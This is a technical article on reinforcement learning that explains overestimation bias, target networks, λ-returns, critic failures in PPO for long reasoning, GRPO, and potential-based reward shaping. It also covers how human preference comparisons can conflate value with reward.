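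Double DQN's correction did little here because the actor changes slowly, which left the current and older networks too similar to correct each other's errors. Two independently trained critics helped more but still overestimated, partly because they learned from the same stored data. Fujimoto and colleagues' TD3 algorithm therefore uses the lower of the two critics' estimates. As the table shows, this can overcorrect, and noisier estimates make the minimum even lower. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates don't spread through later targets as overestimates do.

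### How a rewarded action can select itself

Random errors alone can cause maximisation bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe another way for the maximum to inflate a target, which they call the self-reinforcing trap. It depends on the usual design of Atari networks, in which shared layers turn the screen into a list of features and a separate output for each action turns those features into a value.

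Suppose firing in state s earns a reward of 1 and all later rewards are 0, so the true value of firing is 1. The learner has stored this step and trains on it repeatedly.

1. The update raises the estimate for firing in s.
2. The next screen, s′, looks almost the same and uses the same output for firing, so the estimate for firing in s′ rises too. The other actions have their own outputs, which the update doesn't directly raise.
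3. Firing now has the highest estimate in s′, so its value goes into the target.
4. The target for firing in s becomes 1 plus 0.99 times a number that the previous update raised, and the next update raises both estimates again.

If the estimate in s′ stays equal to the one in s, each full update replaces Q with 1 + 0.99Q, as it would for a state that gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself. The estimate approaches 100, or r/(1 − γ) in general, as if the single reward repeated forever. A step with no reward does not push the estimate up in this way.

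How far the estimate rises depends on how similarly the network represents the two states. If the estimate in s′ moves nine-tenths as far as the one in s, the loop gain is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and the limit falls from 100 to 9.2. If it moves half as far, the limit is just under 2. The limit of r/(1 − γ) also assumes that the estimate in s′ never moves further than the one in s. When it does, the gain can exceed 1, which leads to the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues studied, where the estimate has no such limit.

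Chen and colleagues looked for the trap in the Atari game Alien. In each training batch of 32 stored steps, they counted how often the highest-valued action in the next state matched the action just taken. If the two were unrelated and the highest-valued action was spread evenly across the game's 18 actions, they would match about 1.8 times per batch. They report that the counts were consistently elevated during training. This is weak evidence by itself, because the best action in a maze game like Alien is often to keep moving in the same direction.

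Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the loop. For steps with a positive reward, they barred the target from using the action that had just earned it. Scores on Alien clearly improved. On Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout the difference was smaller, and in some cases the unrestricted version did slightly better. They attribute this to Alien's frequent rewards, and suggest that in games with rarer rewards some self-reinforcement may usefully strengthen a weak signal. The ban also makes the target too low whenever repeating the action really is best.

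### Which errors the learner gets to correct

A learner that collects its own data can correct some of its overestimates, because it tries the actions it overrates and learns from the results. Its underestimates tend to persist because it avoids those actions and gets no new data about them.

Suppose a familiar option always pays 5. A new one pays 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 6. The learner tries the new option once and then keeps choosing it for as long as its average payoff is at least 5. It gives up as soon as the zeros outnumber the tens. Let x be the chance that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 it happens on the first try. Otherwise the learner starts with a ten, and the zeros have to gain one on the tens twice over, so

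x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The relevant solution is x = 2/3, so two-thirds of such learners end up permanently with the worse option. Averaged over all learners, the final estimate of the new option is about 3.1 instead of 6, even though every learner reads every payoff correctly. Swapping the probabilities makes the new option worth only 4. Every learner then eventually drops it, because continued trials outweigh any early luck.

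Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold. They used it to explain why people and organisations avoid risky and unfamiliar options, without assuming that they dislike risk. The bias is stronger against risky options because their payoffs vary more, which makes a bad start more likely. Adapting more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but also keeps learners longer with options that really are bad. Reinforcement learning programs face the same trade-off when they occasionally take a random action. Random trials would eventually correct the estimates of the two-thirds of learners who gave up on the new option, but would slightly reduce their average payoff after that.

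The bias arises even if the learner only samples an option less after poor results, rather than avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that draws two payoffs from an option with a true average of 0. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. On average, a first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6, because the ten new payoffs outweigh the original two, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. With normally distributed payoffs and a standard deviation of 1, learners' final estimates average −0.141, and about 59% of learners finish below zero. The learner weighs every payoff equally, so this isn't confirmation bias in the sense of slanted interpretation.

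Denrell shows that a Bayesian learner that starts from a correct prior and gives small samples less weight is right on average over all the options it might meet. But when payoffs and priors are normally distributed and good early results lead to more sampling, most such learners still underestimate their option, and a minority with high estimates balances them. For learners that simply average the payoffs they observe, the bias fades as samples accumulate, provided that sampling never stops altogether.

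This weakens the case for TD3's low estimates. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, a low estimate spreads less because the learner avoids that action, but avoiding it also keeps the learner from finding out that the estimate is wrong. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) calls the result pessimistic underexploration and trains two actors instead of one so that the learner tries a wider range of actions.

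### Learning from data that another agent collected

In offline learning, overestimates also go uncorrected, because the learner can't try the actions it overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as maximisation bias made harder because the action with the highest estimate may not be in the data. *SMAC* (2026) adds that inflated estimates can train the policy to choose bad actions more often.

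Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) isolated the effect of an agent collecting its own data in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their design follows a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement producing it developed adequate vision. The researchers paired two Double DQN agents with the same architecture and different random starting weights. The active agent played Atari games and learned in the usual way. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order, but its choices never affected the data.

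The passive agents generally did much worse, although the active agents had learned well from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to agree for the actions that the active agent usually took and to differ for the rest. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew during training.

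Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the passive agents' problem but does not cause it. Each passive agent had built its targets from its own poor estimates, so they tested the effect of bootstrapping by giving it the active agent's targets instead. The passive agent then no longer overestimated relative to its partner, but it still failed to play well in all except the easiest games. The remaining explanation was error in the network's estimates for actions that the data rarely contained. A small error in those estimates is enough to make the agent choose one of these actions, which takes it into situations that the data cover even less well.

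In another version, the researchers trained an agent normally and then split it into two identical copies. One stopped learning but kept playing, while the other trained on those games. The learning copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, yet its play deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games. This also happened when it learned to predict the actual returns, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in the target. Its predictions were accurate for the recorded actions but inaccurate for actions that the frozen copy seldom took.

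Several variations point to the same cause. The passive agent did better when the active agent took more random actions, which put more alternative actions into the data. Randomness in the game itself, which adds no new actions, made little difference. A larger store of past experience mostly delayed the decline, and extra training on the same data made it worse. When the passive agent used the active agent's lower layers and trained only the final linear layer, it played as well as the active agent.

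Letting the passive agent train partly on its own experience worked best. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the training data came from the agent's own play, and disappeared when half did. A modest amount of its own play can have this effect because the agent tries the actions it currently rates highest, and overestimating those actions does the most damage.

Recent offline methods try to work without those trials. *SMAC* lists the usual approaches as keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, keeping unrecorded actions out of the target, or lowering the estimates for unrecorded actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) likewise separates methods that restrict the actor from methods that make the critic's estimates more conservative. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its targets from actions whose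 estimates are less uncertain.

The choice between optimism and pessimism is less clear online. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, notes that overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions helps an online learner explore, but can also make the network's parameters explode and leave it less able to learn. That helps to explain why taking the lower of two estimates is common online too, even though it reduces exploration. An offline learner can't try new actions, so it loses no data by underrating one, though it may pass over an action better than any in its dataset.

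## How do practical algorithms keep the training target stable?

In one-step Q-learning, an update that changes an estimate often changes the next target too. Most practical algorithms either keep the target fixed for a while or compute more of it from actual rewards. Some recent methods for training language models don't use value estimates.

### Target networks

The first version of the deep Q-network, in 2013, had no target network, and the 2015 version added one. The algorithm keeps two copies of the value network:

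1. The online network chooses actions and learns from each batch of data.
2. The target network computes the targets, and its parameters stay fixed.
3. After a set number of updates, the algorithm copies the online network's parameters into the target network, and the cycle starts again.

DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm from 2016, copies the online network into the target network gradually. After every update to the online network, the target network's parameters move a small fraction β of the way towards the online network's. If β is 0.01 and the online network doesn't change, the gap halves in about 69 updates.

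The two-state example shows the effect of a periodic copy. A's estimate is w, B's is 2w, and both should be 0. Suppose the learner trains only on the step from A to B and the target network holds w at 10. A's target then stays at 19.8 while the online weight rises toward it. The next copy raises the target to 39.2, and the online weight rises again. If the learner fits each target completely, every copy multiplies the target network's w by 1.98, which is the loop gain.

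Now suppose the learner trains equally on B's step, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. The online weight w settles at 19.8/5 = 3.96, which minimizes (w − 19.8)² + (2w)². Each copy therefore multiplies w by about 0.40. The table shows the results with a step size of 0.1 when the learner copies the weight before the fit is complete.

| Rounds between copies | A only: factor per copy | A only: factor per round | A and B: factor per copy | A and B: factor per round |
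|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.098 | 1.098 | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| 10 | 1.638 | 1.051 | 0.397 | 0.912 |
| 100 | 1.980 | 1.007 | 0.396 | 0.991 |

Longer intervals between target updates slow both divergence and convergence, but don't change which one occurs. Gradual copying doesn't prevent divergence either, since training on A alone with β at 0.01 still makes w grow by about 0.8% per round.

The second network also takes extra memory and computation. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), which refreshes the copy every 100 updates, reports that it adds one more set of parameters and one more pass through the network for each batch. The copy needs no gradients and is discarded after training. In *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, Kobayashi (2026) notes that the extra memory and computation matter for robots, which can carry only limited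 hardware.

### When does a delay make learning converge?

Freezing the target can stop overshooting from growing. Suppose that raising an estimate by 1 lowers its target by 0.5, which can happen when the features of a state and its successor have opposite signs, and that the step size is large enough for each update to move the estimate by 1.5 times its gap from the target. From an estimate of 10, the target is −5 and the update lands on −12.5. The next update lands on 15.6, and the swings keep growing. If the target stays at −5 instead, the estimate goes to −12.5, then to −1.25, and eventually settles at −5. Each time the settled estimate is then used to compute a new frozen target, the error halves again.

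Freezing the target can also make a stable learner diverge. If the gain is −1.5 and each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the target, copying the weights to the target after every update multiplies the estimate by 0.75 each time, so it shrinks toward zero. Fitting the frozen target completely before each copy multiplies the estimate by −1.5, so it diverges. With a single weight and a gain above 1, no copying interval prevents divergence.

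*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) works out the general conditions for stability in linear Q-learning. It compares the two extremes of copying the current estimates into the target after every update, which is ordinary Q-learning, and fitting each frozen target completely before copying. In both cases a matrix maps the error at one copy to the error at the next, but the matrix changes whenever a different action comes to have the highest estimate. Because the eigenvalues of any one matrix are therefore not enough to determine stability, Lee uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate per step that any sequence of these matrices can produce.

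If the joint spectral radius is below 1 for complete fitting, the learner converges with every sufficiently long copying interval and every sufficiently small positive β. If it is below 1 for ordinary Q-learning, the learner converges when it copies the online network to the target network after every update. It then also converges with a β close to 1, provided that the target network moves after the online network has updated. If the target network moves first, it lags one step behind, and this guarantee does not apply.

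An intermediate interval can fail Lee's test even when both extremes pass, and it may pass even when both fail. Failing the test doesn't prove divergence, because a particular run may never go through the sequence of matrices that would make it diverge.

In Lee's result, the error relative to the values that equal the projection of their own targets shrinks to zero. Earlier proofs for linear Q-learning either applied to a modified algorithm, such as one that truncates the values, or left some error. Lee's main proof omits sampling noise, which needs a further standard analysis. It also requires a step size small enough for the online weights to settle on a frozen target, and data that include every action in every state. Training on A alone violates the data requirement, but meeting that requirement is not enough by itself. If B gets a tenth of the training, fitting each frozen target completely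 still multiplies w by 1.37 at each copy.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, with complete fitting, a target network turns one-step learning into a series of regressions, each fitted to targets from the previous one. It too concludes that the target network cannot help if that series diverges on off-policy data.

### How long should the target stay fixed?

When values are stored in a table and updates have no noise, copying them to the target less often only slows learning. By Lee's formula, each interval of m updates between copies multiplies the error by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^m. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the error halves in about 69 updates if the learner copies after every update, about 103 if it copies every 10 updates, and about 658 if it copies every 100.

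Noisy targets give a reason to wait. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, treat each interval as an attempt to find the average target from noisy samples. Their step size starts high after each copy and shrinks until the next one, so a longer interval averages away more noise. For a table of values and an interval of K updates, they show that

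next error ≤ γ × current error + a sampling error proportional to 1/√K

With a fixed interval K between target updates, the error bound levels off above zero, and halving the final error requires making K four times as large. An algorithm with a short interval therefore learns fast and then stalls, while one with a long interval uses many samples to fit early targets that are far from correct anyway.

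Weissmann and colleagues proved that it is better to lengthen the interval as training goes on, by a factor of about γ^(−2/3) per copy. That is about 7% per copy at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.7% at 0.99. To reach an error of ε, the best fixed interval needs a number of samples proportional to log(1/ε)/ε², and the growing one removes the logarithm. (The paper calls the interval the "target update frequency", so a higher frequency there means rarer copies.)

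Growing intervals improve the bound only modestly, but they made a larger difference in experiments. One experiment, on a small grid world with 52 state-action pairs, compared the growing schedule with fixed intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates. Learning plateaued early with the short intervals and converged slowly with the long ones, while the growing schedule made quick progress and kept improving. Growing intervals also steadied a deep Q-network learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The proof covers only tables, where the loop gain is below 1 from the start, so it doesn't guarantee stability for a network whose gain is above 1.

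### Targets with more actual reward in them

The n-step targets that reduced soft divergence in the DQN experiments weaken the loop by using n actual rewards before an estimate. The λ-return avoids the choice of a single n by averaging over all of them, and each extra step gets λ times the weight of the one before. A learner computes it backwards from the end of a recorded stretch of experience:

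Rₜ = rₜ + γ[λRₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′)]

Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary one-step target. With λ at 1, the learner adds up every recorded reward and uses a value estimate only where the recording stops. If the recording runs to the end of the episode, the target is the Monte Carlo return, which uses no estimates.

In the version of the two-state example where B ends the episode, A's λ-return is 0.99 × (1 − λ) × 2w. Raising λ to 0.65 reduces the loop gain from 1.98 at λ = 0 to 0.69. The learner then converges even if it updates only on A, because the return includes what happened after B. Any λ above about 0.495 is enough for convergence.

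The effect is smaller in a long task that was already stable. The total weight on the learner's own estimates is γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ), or 0.972 when γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.65. An error shared by all states then shrinks by 2.8% per full update, compared with 1% when λ is 0.

These targets are noisier, for the same reason as Monte Carlo returns, and the learner must record several steps before computing them. They also cause a problem for off-policy learning. Suppose the cleaning robot drives towards its charger and then, on a random exploratory move, turns away. The one-step target for the first move ignores the turn because it uses the estimate for the best next action. A multi-step target includes the delay from the turn, so it undervalues the move towards the charger. Algorithms such as Retrace correct for this but need more computation.

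### Deep Q-learning without a target network

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) combines λ-returns with layer normalisation and removes the target network. Its algorithm, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), plays many copies of a game at once, trains on the fresh data and then discards it, so it needs no large store of old experience. This keeps the data close to what the current policy visits, although PQN still learns the value of its best action while sometimes taking random ones.

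Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning converges in a sufficiently wide network with layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights, even with off-policy data. Normalisation limits the signals that reach the last layer, whichever states the learner samples, and the penalty controls the instability remaining in that layer's weights. The proof assumes that the parameters stay within a bounded region and doesn't guarantee that the final values are accurate. A strong penalty also pulls every estimate towards 0. In Baird's counterexample, most of the stabilising effect came from normalisation, and the other experiments needed no penalty.

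PQN trained on an Atari game in about an hour, compared with 2.5 hours for PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm. With 300 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a more elaborate descendant of DQN that takes around three days per game. PQN reached human level in 40 of 57 games and did worst in games that are hard to explore. A λ of 0.65 clearly beat one-step targets. Adding a store of a million past steps left PQN's final score the same but made training take about six times as long.

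PQN's speed depends on a fast simulator that can run many games in parallel, which a physical robot doesn't have. PQN also depends on the kind of normalisation it uses. Batch normalisation, which rescales each signal using its average over a batch of inputs, lowered PQN's Atari scores when applied throughout the network. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether this happens because PQN uses one network to predict, build targets and choose actions, each on a different mix of inputs. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) keeps PQN's training method but changes the layers that process the screen.

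Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, removed the target network from an ordinary deep Q-network but kept its store of old data. They measured performance by the area under the learning curve, which depends on both how quickly the agent learns and how well it plays at the end. On 15 Atari games, removing the target network reduced this area by 60% without layer normalisation and by 10% with it. In an offline test on ten games, the reduction with layer normalisation was 26%. Layer normalisation therefore replaces most of what the target network does, but less of it when the learner can't collect new data.

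Vincent and colleagues also tried a compromise: the target keeps an old copy of only the last layer and shares all the earlier layers with the online network. Without normalisation, this cut the loss from 60% to 18% and needed hardly any extra memory. They then added more output layers, each learning from targets provided by the previous one, so that value information travels back several steps at once. With layer normalisation and nine of these layers in training, the network learned 6% better than the version with a full target network, using about half the parameters. With 49 layers it did slightly worse than with nine, perhaps because the shared features could not support so many sets of values.

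### How moving targets can wear out a network

A network trained on changing targets can also lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Early targets consist largely of the network's own inaccurate estimates, and the features it learns to fit them may not suit later targets. Many networks use units that output 0 whenever their input is negative, and a large update can make such a unit's input negative for every example in the data. The unit then has no gradient on those data, so further training on them cannot change its incoming weights. Other units may come to respond almost identically.

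One sign of this damage is a low effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns among a layer's features. If a layer's 500 features vary in only 20 independent ways, the output layer can build its estimates from only 20 patterns.

In the Atari experiments, Vincent and colleagues measured the effective rank of the last hidden layer and how far each update moved the network's own targets. They scaled the target movement to be 1 without a target network. It is 0 with a full target network because updates don't change the separate copy. Freezing only the last layer gave a value in between and brought the effective rank closer to that of the network with a full target copy. Training nine output layers raised the rank much further.

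This fits the idea that moving targets damage the features, but it doesn't test plasticity directly. Vincent and colleagues did not measure how well the trained networks learned something new. The extra output layers also gave the features more to predict, which could raise the rank even if the targets moved just as much.

Current remedies include steadier targets and normalisation. Others change the network's weights directly, by periodically resetting its last layers or reinitialising units that have stopped responding. A reset temporarily lowers performance, and the network then has to relearn from stored data, which PQN doesn't keep.

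### Why critics fail on long reasoning

A similar loop trains language models to reason. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually comes only at the end, when a checker marks the answer. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, limits how far each update can change the policy. It also trains a critic to predict the final reward from each point in the text. The advantage of a token measures how much better the result was than the critic predicted. PPO computes it by adding up the TD errors from that token onwards, scaling each successive error down by another factor of λ. It then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely.

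Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that PPO failed when the model had to write long chains of reasoning. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and the scores fell. The checker gave no extra reward for short answers, so they looked for the cause in the critic.

Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which is a poor starting point because the reward model has learned to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rise as the text gets longer, even if the answer isn't getting any better. Suppose they rise by 0.01 per token. Every step then has a TD error of +0.01 before the final reward arrives. With λ at 0.95, these errors add about 0.2 to the advantage estimate of a token that has hundreds still to follow, but only 0.08 to that of a token with ten.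 This makes the early tokens look better than they are, and the policy shifts towards shorter answers.

The critic's targets were also poor during training. With no discounting and λ at 0.95, the final reward makes up only about 0.6% of the target for a token 100 places before the end, and the critic's estimates for later tokens make up the rest. For a token 1,000 places before the end, the reward's share is smaller than one part in a billion billion. The reward can affect the estimates for early tokens only by first changing many later estimates, as in the three-state chain, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

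Yuan and colleagues corrected both faults in a version called VC-PPO. They first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions were accurate. They then set λ to 1 for the critic's targets, which makes them Monte Carlo returns, while keeping a λ of 0.95 for the policy's advantages to limit noise. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the score rose from 5.6 to 49.0. Reaching that score required both changes.

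VC-PPO uses a different λ for the policy than for the critic, on the argument that subtracting an estimate from the return does not bias the policy's update. This is true of the estimate that PPO subtracts as a baseline. But with λ at 0.95 for the policy, the critic's estimates also stand in for later rewards, so an inaccurate critic can still bias the update. VC-PPO reduces this risk by making the critic more accurate, but the policy's update still depends on the critic's estimates of later rewards.

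### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The training signal doesn't use a learned value estimate, so errors in such an estimate can't feed back into it. The model still influences its own training data because it writes the answers.

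GRPO saves the memory and computation of a critic but has to generate several complete answers to each question. If they are all wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing about correctness from them. Another drawback, according to Yuan and colleagues, is that GRPO learns only from the result of a whole answer. Every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including those in a mistaken step that the model later corrected. A good critic could give these tokens different credit, so Yuan and colleagues expect PPO to have more potential on complex tasks that need a lot of exploration.

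## What happens when value estimates are added to the reward itself?

Designers can also add a learner's value estimates to its reward, so that it gets more reward in situations it already rates highly. Adding the estimate as a plain bonus raises the loop gain and may lead the learner to a different policy, while adding only the change in the estimate from one step to the next leaves the best policy the same.

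Take the state that gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the learner also receives a bonus of b times its estimate V for the state it arrives in. Its target is then

1 + bV + 0.9V

The loop gain is 0.9 + b, and simple arithmetic gives the fixed point as 1/(1 − 0.9 − b).

| Bonus b | Loop gain | Where the estimate settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 |
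| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Nowhere (it rises by 1 each round) |

A bonus of only 5% doubles the estimate. At 20, the bonus is worth 1 per step, as much as the real reward.

In a larger task, this bonus has the same effect as a higher discount factor, because the target already contains γV(s′) and the bonus adds bV(s′). That can change the learner's choices. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as 3.5, so the learner prefers a reward of 5 now. With b at 0.05, the later reward counts as 6.0, so the learner waits for it. When a language model rewards its own answers, its judgement is also part of the reward, though usually not in such a simple form.

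### Paying for changes in value

Designers often add extra rewards, a practice called reward shaping, because a learner that earns nothing until the end of a task gets little guidance. These extra rewards can teach the learner the wrong behavior. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again, instead of trying to win.

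Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to every step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose touching the ball has a potential of 1 and not touching it has a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, the agent gains 0.9 when it reaches the ball and loses 1 when it leaves, so going back and forth earns nothing after discounting.

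The best policy doesn't change because the potentials cancel along any path. Starting from s₀, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. If A, B and C in the three-state chain have potentials of 1, 4 and 6, the extra rewards are 2.6, 1.4 and −6, and their discounted sum is 2.6 + 1.26 − 4.86 = −1. Any other route from A would also lose 1, so the ranking of the routes stays the same.

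The potentials can be any numbers, including bad guesses. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding terms based on potentials may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The TD error has this same form. With the value estimates as potentials, the real reward plus the shaping reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s). A learner rewarded with TD errors computed from a fixed set of estimates would therefore have the same best policy as under the real reward, even if those estimates were wrong. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) trains agents using values learned from observation alone. It warns that an agent that directly maximises an inaccurate value function may get stuck in a poor area, and offers the difference form as an alternative.

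Shaping can still affect how quickly the agent learns. When value estimates are stored in a table, a fixed potential has the same effect on the agent's choices as starting the estimates at Φ(s) instead of 0, so a good potential starts the agent closer to the correct values, while a bad one adds errors it has to unlearn.

### Potentials that change during learning

A learner's own estimates change as it trains, so they aren't fixed potentials. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the potentials still cancel if the learner uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

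F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the learner arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. Suppose B's potential is 4 when the learner arrives and rises to 7 before it leaves. The learner gained 4 on arrival, so it must lose 4 on departure. If it loses 7 instead, the extra loss of 3 stays in the total and could change which route looks best.

Devlin and Kudenko showed that a learner can settle even if the potentials never do, contrary to what other researchers had assumed, and demonstrated this with random potentials. Their proof requires a learner that chooses actions based on the differences between the actions' values, as most learners do. They also showed that changing potentials are not equivalent to any choice of starting values, because the potentials keep influencing which actions the learner tries.

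Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, used the learner's current estimate as the potential, multiplied by a constant η (eta). In the one-state loop, the target becomes

1 + 0.9V + η(0.9V − V) = 1 + (0.9 − 0.1η)V

With η at 0.05, the gain falls to 0.895 and the estimate settles at 9.52. When the estimate was added as a plain bonus of the same size, it settled at 20. In general, every state's value settles at its original value divided by 1 + η. Within a state, all action values fall by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

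Adamczyk and colleagues proved convergence for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.053 when γ is 0.9. There is an upper limit because full updates can make errors grow when η is larger. For example, if η is 0.1 and two states that lead to each other have errors of +1 and −1, a full update changes the first state's error to −0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.1 × (−1) = −1.09 and the second's to +1.09. Smaller steps prevent this growth. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the errors by about 0.79.

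This may help explain why much larger values of η worked in practice. The proven limit is 0.005 at the usual discount factor of 0.99, but the best overall setting on 40 Atari games was around 2. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six, but these counts use the best of six settings for each game, which overstates the method's benefit.

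### When the estimates are a person's

Developers often can't write down a reward function for what they want. Instead, they show people pairs of outputs or short clips of behaviour, ask which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the answers. They then use the model's score as the reward. But people's choices depend partly on what they expect to happen next, so their value estimates can end up in the reward.

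*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Her choice alone doesn't reveal whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

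They call it conflation when a reward function mixes the true reward r with the value V\*. Formally, a learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling by a positive constant and adding another constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. Their tasks never end and have no discounting, so they judge a policy by its average reward per step. V\* is the total future reward under the best policy, after subtracting that policy's average from every step.

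Their main example has three states:

- The common state gives a reward of 0. If the agent chooses "move", it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is.
- The instrumental goal gives −1. "Move" leads to the terminal goal, and "stay" keeps the agent where it is.
- The terminal goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

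With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, from staying at the instrumental goal forever.

The instrumental goal has a high value even though its reward is negative, because the reward of 20 is one step away. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. The table compares the two policies' scores under r̂ at different degrees of conflation.

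| Degree of conflation | r̂ per step, always moving | r̂ per step, staying at the instrumental goal | True average of the policy that r̂ favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.186 | −1.00 | 0.186 |
| 5% | 0.196 | −0.02 | 0.186 |
| 7% | 0.200 | 0.37 | −1 |
| 100% | 0.377 | 18.63 | −1 |

Conflation does no harm until about 6.1%, when the agent switches to the worst possible policy. The switch comes so early because the agent can spend at most one step in 102 at the terminal goal but can spend every step at the instrumental goal. Even a small reward at the instrumental goal therefore adds up to more than an occasional reward of 20 at the terminal goal.

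Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under r̂ averages −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the extended version, they prove this for ε below a third of that minimum and M above 9 divided by the minimum's square. These conditions are stricter than necessary. For 7% conflation, they require M above about 1,800, but 20 is enough in the example.

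### Why short comparisons teach a reward model about value

Suppose a person compares two one-step clips of the cleaning robot. Both start in the same corridor, but the robot moves towards its charger in one and away from it in the other. It doesn't reach the charger in either clip, so both earn a reward of 0. The person will still usually prefer the clip where the robot moves towards the charger, because it ends closer to its goal.

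In a standard reward model, choices depend only on the rewards inside the clips, so the position nearer the charger must have a higher reward. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) make the same point with a robot crossing a grid towards treasure.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed a model of how people make such choices. In the model, a person scores a clip by adding up its rewards and then adding V, the value they expect from its final state. Marklund and Van Roy call this sum the bootstrapped return, since it ends with an estimate just as a TD target does. The probability of choosing one clip over the other is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

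For two one-step clips from s₀ that end in s₁ and s₁′, the scores are r(s₀) + V(s₁) and r(s₀) + V(s₁′). The first reward is the same in both, so only the values affect the choice. The standard reward model instead scores the clips as r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) and r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁′). Fitting it to the choices therefore gives

r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′)

Marklund and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant. They assume unlimited data, choices that follow the bootstrapped return exactly, and a reward model that can assign any number to each state.

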